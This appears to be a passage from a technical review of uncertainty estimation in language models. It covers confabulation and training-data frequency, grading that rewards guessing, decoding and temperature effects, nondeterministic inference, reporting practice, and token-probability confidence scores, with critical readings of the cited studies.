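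In older studies, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned the relevant entity, and Mallen and colleagues found that models were reliable only for popular entities. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a model with public training data, through six stages of training. How often a fact appeared in that data strongly predicted whether the model recalled it, and the link emerged early in training and grew stronger.

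Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked the references against databases, and another model judged whether they were relevant. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

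where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ the number of scholarly works on the topic. Model size explained 42% of the variation in quality and topic frequency another 18%. Under this fit, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many papers. Even the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

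The number of works is only a stand-in for frequency in the training data, which Smith and colleagues couldn't see. A topic with 32 works also has far fewer right answers to find, so part of the gap may not come from memory. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, though the others ran its validation, in which it agreed with human ratings 94% of the time. Still, the direction matches the OLMo result, where the training data was available. A topic's popularity should therefore help an estimator, though only weakly for any single answer.

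### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline questions about facts it never learned, but right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing instead. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the question alone and then with an added rule that gave no credit for abstaining:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
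|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, with the rule | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, with the rule | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the plain questions. But if one point were deducted for each mistake, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

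The added rule made GPT-5-mini answer many more questions. If its other answers stayed about the same, about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the rule. Without the rule, it had mostly declined questions it would have answered wrong, so it must have had some usable information about its chance of error. A user who sees only the answers written under the rule doesn't get that information.

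The same conflict affects methods for reducing errors. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the score that subtracts one point per wrong answer from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. These results don't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers trying to raise accuracy. Measuring that would require comparing models trained toward different scores.

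### Where stated confidence comes from

A model learns from its training text to write that it is 90% sure. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, Xia (2026) asks whether the text behind such statements is about the subject of the question or merely contains expressions of confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) report the underlying experiment in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*.

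Researchers asked open models a question and then asked for the probability that the answer was correct. For each case, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer (content texts) and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the reply (confidence texts). They estimated each text's influence on the stated confidence by comparing gradients, which show how a model's parameters or inputs would have to change to make a given text more probable. A training text counted as influential if its gradient pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for the stated confidence. The researchers then compared each content text with each confidence text.

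Content texts had more influence in about 59% of comparisons for OLMo2-7B and 54% for the older OLMo-7B, but only 44% for the larger OLMo2-13B. The researchers conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The evidence for this is weak. For OLMo2-13B, the content texts had the higher average influence, so the result depends on the measure. The search matched words instead of meanings, and nobody retrained the models without the texts to see whether their confidence changed. A model also has to learn the format of a probability, and a text about expressing confidence could help it report a well-founded internal estimate.

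### Ambiguous prompts

An ambiguous prompt, such as the earlier question about the first Harry Potter movie, doesn't specify what the user means, and more training data wouldn't provide that information.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou et al., 2024) proposed a way to detect ambiguous questions. One model writes several clarified versions of the question, and the model under test answers each of them. The method averages the answer distributions and splits the total entropy with the earlier formula for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, using clarifications in place of candidate models. This substitution reverses what the two parts mean, so disagreement between clarified versions indicates ambiguity, and the entropy that remains after clarification indicates a lack of knowledge.

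Suppose "Who won the championship in 2024?" is equally likely to refer to football or basketball. For each sport, the model gives the right team with probability 0.9 and one wrong team with probability 0.1, and no team appears under both. The total entropy is about 1.02, of which 0.69 comes from the choice of sport and 0.33 from uncertainty about the winner. Since the larger part comes from the choice of sport, a system could ask the user which one they mean before it searches for the result. But if the first model doesn't produce a clarification for basketball, the score won't reflect the ambiguity. And if the model under test gives the same wrong team every time within each sport, the entropy from uncertainty about the winner is zero even though both answers are wrong.

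### Sensitivity to wording

Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers because the model computes its probabilities from the exact tokens. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a rewording that moves two percentage points from the first to the second changes the greedy answer.

Xia reports that confidence scores, too, are often unstable when the prompt changes, and that they often stay the same when the meaning of the answer changes. "Canberra" is the capital of Australia however someone phrases the question, so an estimator shouldn't give it 0.9 for one phrasing and 0.6 for another. An added instruction, however, can change what the user is asking for. Guesses were welcome under the scoring rule given to GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, so it was reasonable for its wrong answers to rise sharply.

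### Helpful and misleading context

Many systems put search results or earlier messages into the prompt. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested what happens when this material is wrong. The questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two datasets that include supporting passages, and a model rewrote 3,000 of the passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct one and with the false one.

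Without a passage in the prompt, the share of right answers varied widely between questions. It was mostly close to 1 with the correct passage and mostly close to 0 with the false one. With the false passage, models usually gave wrong answers to some questions that they had usually answered correctly on their own.

Zhou and colleagues also measured uncertainty on the questions whose answers switched between right and wrong. Uncertainty fell when a correct passage fixed the answers, but it stayed low when a false passage made them wrong, so the score was little help in detecting these errors. Their measure is debatable because it treats the model's raw token scores as amounts of evidence. Adding the same number to every raw score lowers this uncertainty without changing any of the token probabilities. The drop in correctness doesn't depend on that choice, but it does depend on what counts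 as right, since a user who asks what a passage claims would want the model to follow it.

Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, turned this sensitivity into a test. They ask a model a question, put its answer into the prompt as one possible answer, and ask again. A search result can be real evidence, so a model should sometimes change its mind after reading one. Its own earlier answer contains no new information about the world. If the model's answers followed the true distribution, the second would therefore be independent of the first, and the mutual information

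$$I(y_1; y_2) = \sum_{y_1, y_2} p(y_1, y_2) \ln \frac{p(y_1, y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

would be zero. Suppose a model first gives each of two answers half of the time. If it then repeats whichever one it sees in the prompt 90% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.37.

Mutual information helps with questions that have several right answers. In the earlier example of primes below 20, the entropy was high although every answer was right, but the mutual information is zero if the first prime doesn't affect the second. However, if the prompt's wording leads the model to think it should give a different prime, it will avoid the first one, and the mutual information rises to 0.13.

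Mutual information is also only a lower bound on how far the model's answers are from the true distribution, so a high value suggests a problem, but a low value doesn't rule out an error. A model that answers "Sydney" whatever the prompt contains scores zero, just like one that always answers "Canberra".

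## Can the decoding procedure be ignored?

Dhamani and Maher set the decoding procedure aside in one sentence, on the grounds that it "can be standardized and thus ignored". They don't spell out the argument, but it is easy to reconstruct. Whoever runs the system chooses the decoding procedure, knows exactly what it is and can use the same one for every prompt. If two answers come from the same procedure and only one is right, the procedure can't explain the difference. An estimator that looks for the cause should look at the model and the prompt instead. (When the procedure is random, luck also plays a part, but an estimator that scores a particular answer can see which one came up.)

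"Ignoring" the decoding procedure could mean holding it fixed, averaging over several procedures, or assuming that the choice makes no difference. The argument only supports holding it fixed. Averaging requires running more than one procedure, and whether the choice matters has to be tested by experiment. Dhamani and Maher seem to have doubts about ignoring the procedure themselves. Earlier in the same survey, they warn that poor token choices may compound when a system writes millions of tokens, until it strays from its instructions. They add that the evidence is limited and comes from long-form storytelling.

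### What a change of temperature does

Suppose a question has three possible answers, each one token long, and the model gives them logits (raw scores) of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.44, so an entropy-based uncertainty estimate falls by about half, even though the top answer is no more likely to be true.

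Temperature does change how often the system gives that answer. If the top answer is right, sampling is correct 67% of the time at temperature 1 and 87% of the time at 0.5. If the second answer is right, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces accuracy from 24% to 12%. A lower temperature therefore helps on questions where the model's top answer is right and hurts on the others.

Temperature can change the order of the scores as well as their size, so a curve fitted to marked answers may not be enough to correct them. Suppose the model splits its probability evenly between two answers to question A. On question B, it gives one answer 0.7, and thirty others share the remaining 0.3 equally. At temperature 1, the entropy is 0.69 for A and 1.63 for B, so B looks more uncertain. At temperature 0.5, A stays at 0.69 while B drops to 0.06. Two operators who each use a fixed temperature, one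 at 1 and the other at 0.5, would therefore reject different questions.

### Nine ways of choosing tokens

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, tested how much the decoding procedure affects uncertainty scores. They compared nine deterministic procedures on trivia questions, news summaries, German-to-English translation and programming problems. One of their two scores was the probability of the whole output, and they measured how well it ranked outputs by PRR, multiplied by 100. These are the averages for two chat models:

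| Decoding procedure | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Contrastive search | 31.4 | 24.0 |
| DoLa | 30.8 | 19.7 |
| Beam search | 26.5 | 14.0 |
| Diverse beam search | 23.9 | 12.8 |
| Contrastive decoding | not reported | −19.1 |

Contrastive search reduces repetition by avoiding tokens whose internal representation is too similar to that of an earlier token. Contrastive decoding runs a second, much smaller model and subtracts its token scores from those of the main model. DoLa compares the model's final layer with an earlier one and favors tokens that gained probability between the two layers. Diverse beam search adds a penalty to beam search for partial answers that resemble each other.

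The choice of decoding procedure can matter a great deal. With the same model and the same kind of score, PRR ranges from 24 down to −19 depending on the procedure, and a negative value is worse than rejecting outputs at random. Hashimoto and colleagues think that some procedures distort the model's probabilities so much that those probabilities no longer track quality. Scoring the finished text with the model's original probabilities could test this, because it would separate the procedure's effect on the answer from its effect on the score.

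The evidence that contrastive search is better than greedy decoding is much weaker. Contrastive search leads by one point or less on both models, and the researchers tuned its settings separately for each task and quality measure, while greedy decoding has no settings to tune. On a third model, Llama2-7B-Chat, the paper prints averages of 21.6 for contrastive search and 21.0 for greedy decoding. But the seven results behind each average give 24.5 for contrastive search and 24.6 for greedy decoding, which puts greedy decoding slightly ahead.

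A decoding procedure can also improve the answers but make the uncertainty scores worse. On the programming problems, Llama2-7B-Chat solved 35% with greedy decoding and 47% with SLED, a procedure meant to make outputs more factual, but PRR fell from −11 to −41. With only 164 problems, each PRR has a standard error of about 9 points, but the drop is still large. Someone choosing a decoding procedure by PRR alone would have rejected SLED, even though it produced the most working programs.

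The ranking of procedures also depended on how the model was trained. Beam search gave better PRR in more cases when Llama3-8B was trained only on example answers than when it was also trained on human preferences. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the ranking could be different for newer models.

### Varying one thing at a time

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tried to measure decoding separately from the prompt and the model. They produced five answers to each question in three different ways:

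- For the prompt, they had another model write five paraphrases of the question and answered each one with greedy decoding.
- For the model's knowledge, they fine-tuned five slightly different copies of it on the dataset's training questions and took one greedy answer from each.
- For decoding, they kept the prompt and the model fixed and sampled five answers at temperature 0.7.

In each case the score was the semantic entropy of the five answers. The table gives the AUROC of each score on trivia questions and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

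| Dataset and model | Prompt wording | Model copies | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On trivia, the spread from decoding predicted errors for both models, but the spread from paraphrasing predicted them better for the larger one. The two scores also worked well together, with 17% of answers wrong when both were low and 83% wrong when both were high. The copies of the model didn't help predict errors on trivia, perhaps because one round of light fine-tuning left them almost identical.

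The mathematics results are hard to trust. An AUROC of 0.334 means that wrong answers usually got lower uncertainty than right ones. The calibration errors on GSM8K run from 0.81 to 0.93, which is only possible if nearly all the scores are at one end of the scale while the true error rate is near the other. The cause could be a failure of the scores or a problem with the labels.

There is good reason to doubt the correctness labels. The main text counts an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) is at least 0.3, but one of the paper's own examples of an error would pass this test. Asked about Walter Matthau's first film, Gemma answered "The Gangster" instead of "The Kentuckian". Both titles have two words and share "The", so the overlap is 0.5. The appendix describes a stricter test, in which the answer and the reference must imply each other, and it isn't clear which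 test produced the table.

Five samples are also very few, so an answer with a 10% chance of coming up will be missing from all five 59% of the time. As Taparia and colleagues acknowledge, the three scores can't be added to give a total, because an ambiguous prompt also makes sampled answers vary more.

They also compared decoding procedures and found that errors were much easier to detect with random ones, such as temperature sampling, than with greedy decoding or beam search. Their score almost guarantees this result, because five greedy answers to the same prompt should be identical and so have zero entropy. Hashimoto and colleagues scored a single output by its probability and found that sampling made hardly any difference. On Llama2-7B-Chat, the average PRR was 31.2 with greedy decoding, 30.8 with temperature sampling and 31.0 with top-p sampling. Whether randomness helps therefore depends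 on whether the estimator needs different answers to compare.

Random decoding can also cause errors. When Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoon, it always gave the right answer, John Astin, with greedy decoding, but sometimes said Ted Cassidy with temperature sampling.

### Which temperature to use

An estimator that compares samples needs a temperature high enough for the samples to differ. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), an early paper on estimators that need only a model's text, reported that lowering the temperature to 0.5 made uncertainty harder to estimate. But if the temperature is too high, the samples include answers the model would hardly ever give in normal use.

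The best sampling temperature differs between recent studies. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates the probability of a label by sampling many responses, temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 worked best. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) samples several completions at each step of a chain of reasoning and checks whether their entropy changes steadily in one direction. Chains that passed this check were more accurate than the rest by 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. The paper suggests that low temperatures hide uncertainty and high ones add noise, but the gap was largest at the lowest temperature. With 300 questions, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the differences between temperatures may well be due to chance.

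Some researchers vary the temperature instead of choosing one. Monte Carlo Temperature, which Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues proposed in 2025, draws it at random. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025), which has models write logic programs, uses a schedule in which each sample gets a different temperature. In effect, these methods sample from an averaged distribution,

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k \, p_{T_k}(y \mid x)$$

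where $w_k$ is the share of samples drawn at temperature $T_k$. In the example with three answers, drawing half of the samples at temperature 1 and half at 0.5 gives the top answer a probability of 0.77 and an entropy of 0.67. This protects against a single bad choice, but someone still has to choose the range of temperatures and the weights. With more of the samples at 0.5, the entropy would be lower.

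Averaging over temperatures also measures something different from what a system's users need to know. If the system always runs at temperature 0.7, they need to know how often its answers are right at 0.7. Samples from other temperatures may help to predict that, but only a test on answers marked right or wrong can show whether they do.

### When the service controls the settings

Dhamani and Maher assumed that the operator can standardize decoding. Someone who runs an open model can, but many people now use models through services that don't allow it. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that a GPT-5 model doesn't accept a temperature of 0.2, only the default of 1. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes a message saying that reasoning models don't support token log-probabilities. The restrictions vary between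 models and modes. A table compiled by users in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when reasoning effort is set to "none".

Anthropic reduced this control in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it told developers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. It removed both settings starting with Claude Opus 4.7, and the later Claude 5 Sonnet also lacks them. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, a temperature sent to that model through OpenRouter has no effect.

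A service that ignores a setting is more dangerous for an evaluator than one that rejects it, because an error would reveal the problem. If a test script sets the temperature to 0 and the service ignores it, the script keeps running, and the evaluator may publish results for "greedy decoding" that came from sampling.

If a provider fixes the temperature, every user gets the same setting, which standardizes decoding in a sense. Evaluators can still sample repeatedly and compare the answers. But they can't get the greedy answer or test whether another temperature would reveal more errors, and they may not notice if the provider changes the procedure.

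### Different answers at temperature zero

Even an operator with full control may not get the same answer twice, including at temperature zero, where the output should not vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

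This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. This changes a greedy answer only when the top two tokens are almost tied, but once one token changes, the rest of the text can be completely different.

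Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a seed controls the random draws and not the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a faster version with an average slowdown of about 34%. That version also accepts a seed for each request, so users can repeat random samples exactly.

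Rounding can change accuracy as well as wording. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. The contest has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

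The software that runs the model, called the inference engine, can matter even more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a standard reference implementation, using the same weights, prompts and greedy decoding. They ran one request at a time to rule out effects from batching. A small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference and 61.9% with the engine Ollama, but for three of the five models tested, GSM8K scores varied by less than half a point. The researchers attribute the differences to rounding and the engines' default settings. These defaults can adjust token scores without the user asking for it, but they are easy to correct once someone notices them.

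In uncertainty estimation, an evaluator may judge the correctness of one output but compute the uncertainty score from another. This can happen when people judge a set of greedy answers and the evaluator later reruns the prompts to collect token probabilities. If some answers change between runs, their labels no longer match the scored texts. Saving the original answers and scoring those avoids the problem. Yuan and colleagues also warn that variation from rounding gets mixed into measurements of the model's own uncertainty.

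However, a change in the text doesn't always change the label. Both versions of the Feynman sentence are true, because Queens is part of New York City.

### What an evaluator should fix and report

Researchers can reasonably ignore the decoding procedure only after they have fixed and reported it. A paper should give the temperature, any top-p limit, the number of samples and, for beam search, the number of partial answers kept. If the extra samples used to estimate uncertainty come from a different procedure than the answer being tested, the paper should give these settings for both. If the score uses token probabilities, the paper should also specify whether they were taken before or after the temperature adjustment.

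The maximum answer length also belongs on the list. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with greedy decoding and changed only this limit. Accuracy was 0.08% with 8 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024, because the short limit cut off every answer. An evaluator who labels unfinished answers as wrong is then testing whether the estimator can predict that an answer will hit the length limit. The rule for extracting the final answer matters for the same reason. Three such rules, applied to the same saved outputs, gave accuracies from 55% to 90%.

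For an open model, the report should also name the exact model version, the engine and its version, the number format, the hardware and the batch size. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single greedy run, and several random runs with error bars otherwise. For a model behind a service, the evaluator can record the date, the model's full name, and which settings the service accepted, rejected or ignored. Sending a few prompts many times at temperature zero shows roughly how much the answers still vary.

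Reporting results at only one temperature doesn't show whether they depend on that temperature. If an estimator ranks answers better than the others at temperature 1, testing all of them again at 0.5 and 0.7 would show whether it still does at those settings. If the evaluator instead picks the best temperature for each estimator, they should do so on a separate set of marked questions and give every estimator the same amount of tuning.

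## What do the model's token probabilities say about correctness?

Once the decoding procedure is fixed, the confidence scores that require the least extra computation come from the token probabilities the model already computes as it writes. Dhamani and Maher put these scores in the consistency-based family, alongside methods that compare several outputs, and token probabilities fit there because they determine how often repeated outputs would agree. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, two independent samples at temperature 1 will both be that answer 81% of the time. At a probability of 0.3, this happens 9% of the time. A concentrated distribution therefore predicts agreement without a second sample, but the most probable answer may still be wrong.

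### Three scores from the same tokens

The simplest score is the sequence probability, the product of the answer's token probabilities. Researchers usually take its negative logarithm, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which rises with uncertainty:

$$\text{NLL}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The length-normalized probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

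$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$$

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its sequence probability is 0.36, its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 1.02, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.71.

Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens that decoding didn't pick:

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

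At each position, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution is the same whichever token is sampled, so unlike the sampled token's own probability, it doesn't show when the model has picked an unlikely token.

### Long answers

Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it falls as an answer gets longer, even when every token is highly probable. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a sequence probability of 0.36.

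Averaging removes this penalty, but high probabilities on other tokens can then mask a low probability on the one that matters. Suppose a model answers a question with a year, which is a single token with a probability of 0.2. If the year is the whole answer, the geometric mean is 0.20. If it ends a sentence whose 19 other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.91, even though the year is no more likely to be right.

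*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) found both problems in systems where a small model answers first and passes doubtful questions to a larger one. In French-to-English translation with two sizes of Google's FLAN-T5, the system passed on too many long outputs when it used the sum of log-probabilities, and too many short ones when it used the average. The model gave later tokens higher probabilities on average, so short outputs consisted mostly of the less certain early tokens.

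They also tried quantiles of the token log-probabilities. The lowest quantile is the least likely token, which picks up repetitions and unknown characters. No single quantile worked everywhere, so they trained a small network to combine several quantiles with the sum and the average. The table shows how much each rule improved on passing questions at random, as a percentage change in the area under the curve of quality against the share passed on:

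| Task | Sum | Average | Least likely token | 0.8 quantile | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| MNLI (logical inference) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| TyDiQA, Swahili questions | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

The sum and the average can each do worse than chance on a task where the other does well. The trained rule was best or tied for best on 10 of 17 datasets, so it is a safer choice but not always the best. It also needs marked answers, which makes it a learned estimator. On tasks with right and wrong answers, it was trained to predict whether the smaller model was wrong and the larger one right, so a question that both got wrong counted as one to leave with the smaller model. That target suits a cascade but isn't quite the same as correctness.

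Answer length can also make an uncertainty score look better than it is. Long answers tend to have low sequence probability, so they are scored as uncertain. They also tend to be labeled wrong under the usual form of ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, because the extra words lower the overlap. The score and the label then agree because of length, whether or not the answer is correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested this on four datasets and four models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Using an answer's token or character count as the uncertainty score was competitive with proper uncertainty methods under word-overlap labels, but ranked last when language models judged correctness.

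*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that even length-normalized scores still depend on length. Its correction models how scores vary with length, then keeps only the part of each score that length doesn't explain. This improved results on translation, summarization and question answering, but it could make them worse where length is itself a sign of error. In Gupta and colleagues' translations, for example, the longest outputs often contained repeated text.

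### Entropy over whole answers

Predictive entropy is the usual name for the entropy over complete answers introduced earlier. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens. The usual solution, which goes back to Malinin and Gales in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), is a Monte Carlo estimate. It draws $N$ answers from the model and averages their NLLs:

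$$\hat{H}(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(y^{(n)} \mid x), \qquad y^{(n)} \sim p(y \mid x)$$

In the earlier example, where "Canberra" has probability 0.7 and "Sydney" has 0.3, the true entropy is 0.61. Three samples will all be "Canberra" 34% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.36. If all three are "Sydney", the estimate is 1.20. Long answers also raise the estimate, so a common variant divides each sample's NLL by its number of tokens.

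### Is one greedy answer enough?

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the sampling is often unnecessary. They replace the logarithmic score behind entropy with a zero-one score. The resulting uncertainty measure is $1 - p(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely answer, which is the chance of error from the earlier decision problem. Using $-\ln p(y^* \mid x)$ instead gives the same ranking.

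Finding $y^*$ exactly is also impossible, so they take the greedy answer and call its NLL G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \max_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the earlier example, greedy decoding found an answer with probability 0.30 and missed one with probability 0.36, so G-NLL is 1.20 instead of 1.02. G-NLL can therefore be too high, but in simulations with short sequences and a vocabulary of 20 tokens, greedy decoding usually came close to the right value.

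The paper also argues that entropy can take more samples to estimate than a likely answer takes to find. If the log-probabilities of possible answers span a range of 20, the paper's bound requires about 740 samples to estimate the entropy within 1 of its true value with 95% confidence. With the same confidence, 10 samples are enough to find an answer whose log-probability is within 1 of the most likely answer's, if such answers have a combined probability of 0.3. Both numbers are guaranteed to be enough, but fewer samples may suffice, so the real gap may be smaller.

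The experiments covered six models from the Llama 3.1 and Falcon Mamba families on trivia, search questions and simple arithmetic. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best sampling method, a version of semantic entropy, and 0.677 for predictive entropy with ten samples. G-NLL scored highest in 13 of 18 comparisons.

That is a strong result for a score that takes almost no extra computation. But the five comparisons that G-NLL lost include all three on the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, the largest model and the closest to the chat systems people use. G-NLL's lead also depends partly on how the answers are marked. On short answers from the smaller instruction-tuned Llama, the lead was 0.024 with a word-overlap measure and 0.013 with a language model as judge.

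Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, reply that a single answer leaves out too much. Their score, PRO, uses the $K$ most probable of ten generated answers, with probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$:

$$\text{PRO}(x) = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

This treats all the remaining probability as belonging to answers as likely as the $K$-th one. The remaining answers can't be more likely than the $K$-th, so the result never exceeds the true entropy. For "Canberra" and "Sydney", $K = 1$ gives 0.36, the NLL of "Canberra", and $K = 2$ gives the full entropy, 0.61.

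PRO's average AUROC over five models and three datasets was 0.739, against 0.715 for the NLL of the most likely answer and 0.646 for the length-normalized version. About two thirds of PRO's gain over the NLL comes from two of the fifteen comparisons, both with Llama2-13B. PRO also has a probability cut-off that the researchers tuned on about 100 examples for each model and dataset, while the NLL needs no tuning. PRO needs several answers, so it loses most of the reduction in computation that made G-NLL attractive.

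### Monte Carlo dropout

The derivation of G-NLL has a second term, which measures how much the predictions of other models that fit the training data would differ from this model's. Aichberger and colleagues leave it out because it is very hard to estimate. Without it, the score depends only on this model's own probabilities, so it can't be more reliable than they are.

Monte Carlo dropout is an older attempt to measure this kind of disagreement. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Normally all the units are on when the network makes predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off and runs the same input many times. *I Beg to Differ* (2021), a study of online disputes, used 30 runs, with their mean as the prediction and their standard deviation as its uncertainty. Runs that all give a probability of 0.7 have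 the same mean as runs split evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, but the standard deviation is zero in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Sampling from one fixed network can't reveal that difference. Monte Carlo dropout requires many runs of the model and access to its internals.

Dhamani and Maher give Tree of Uncertain Thoughts as their example of a consistency-based method and describe it as applying Monte Carlo dropout. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Mo and Xin, 2023) also uses the term, but its procedure is only "inspired by" Monte Carlo dropout. The procedure draws 20 samples at a range of temperatures without switching off any units, so the variation comes from decoding.

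Mo and Xin build on Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes partial solutions, rates how promising each one is and continues from the best. They take the variance of each partial solution's sampled ratings as its uncertainty $u$, and continue from those with the highest $v/u$, where $v$ is the rating. On 100 hard rounds of Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Llama-2-70B solved 65% with their method and 56% with ordinary Tree of Thoughts.

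With 100 games, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and the extra samples may account for some of the gain. Dividing by the variance can also make the search prefer a step that the model consistently rates low. For example, a step rated 1 with a variance of 0.1 beats a step rated 5 with a variance of 1. The experiment shows that the search improved, but it doesn't test whether $u$ predicts errors.

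### Which words matter

Sequence probability is the probability of one exact text, but a correct answer can have many wordings. If a model assigns 0.4 to "Canberra" and 0.35 to "It's Canberra", the more likely text scores 0.4, although the model assigns at least 0.75 to the city. Grouping answers by meaning recovers the total but requires more samples.

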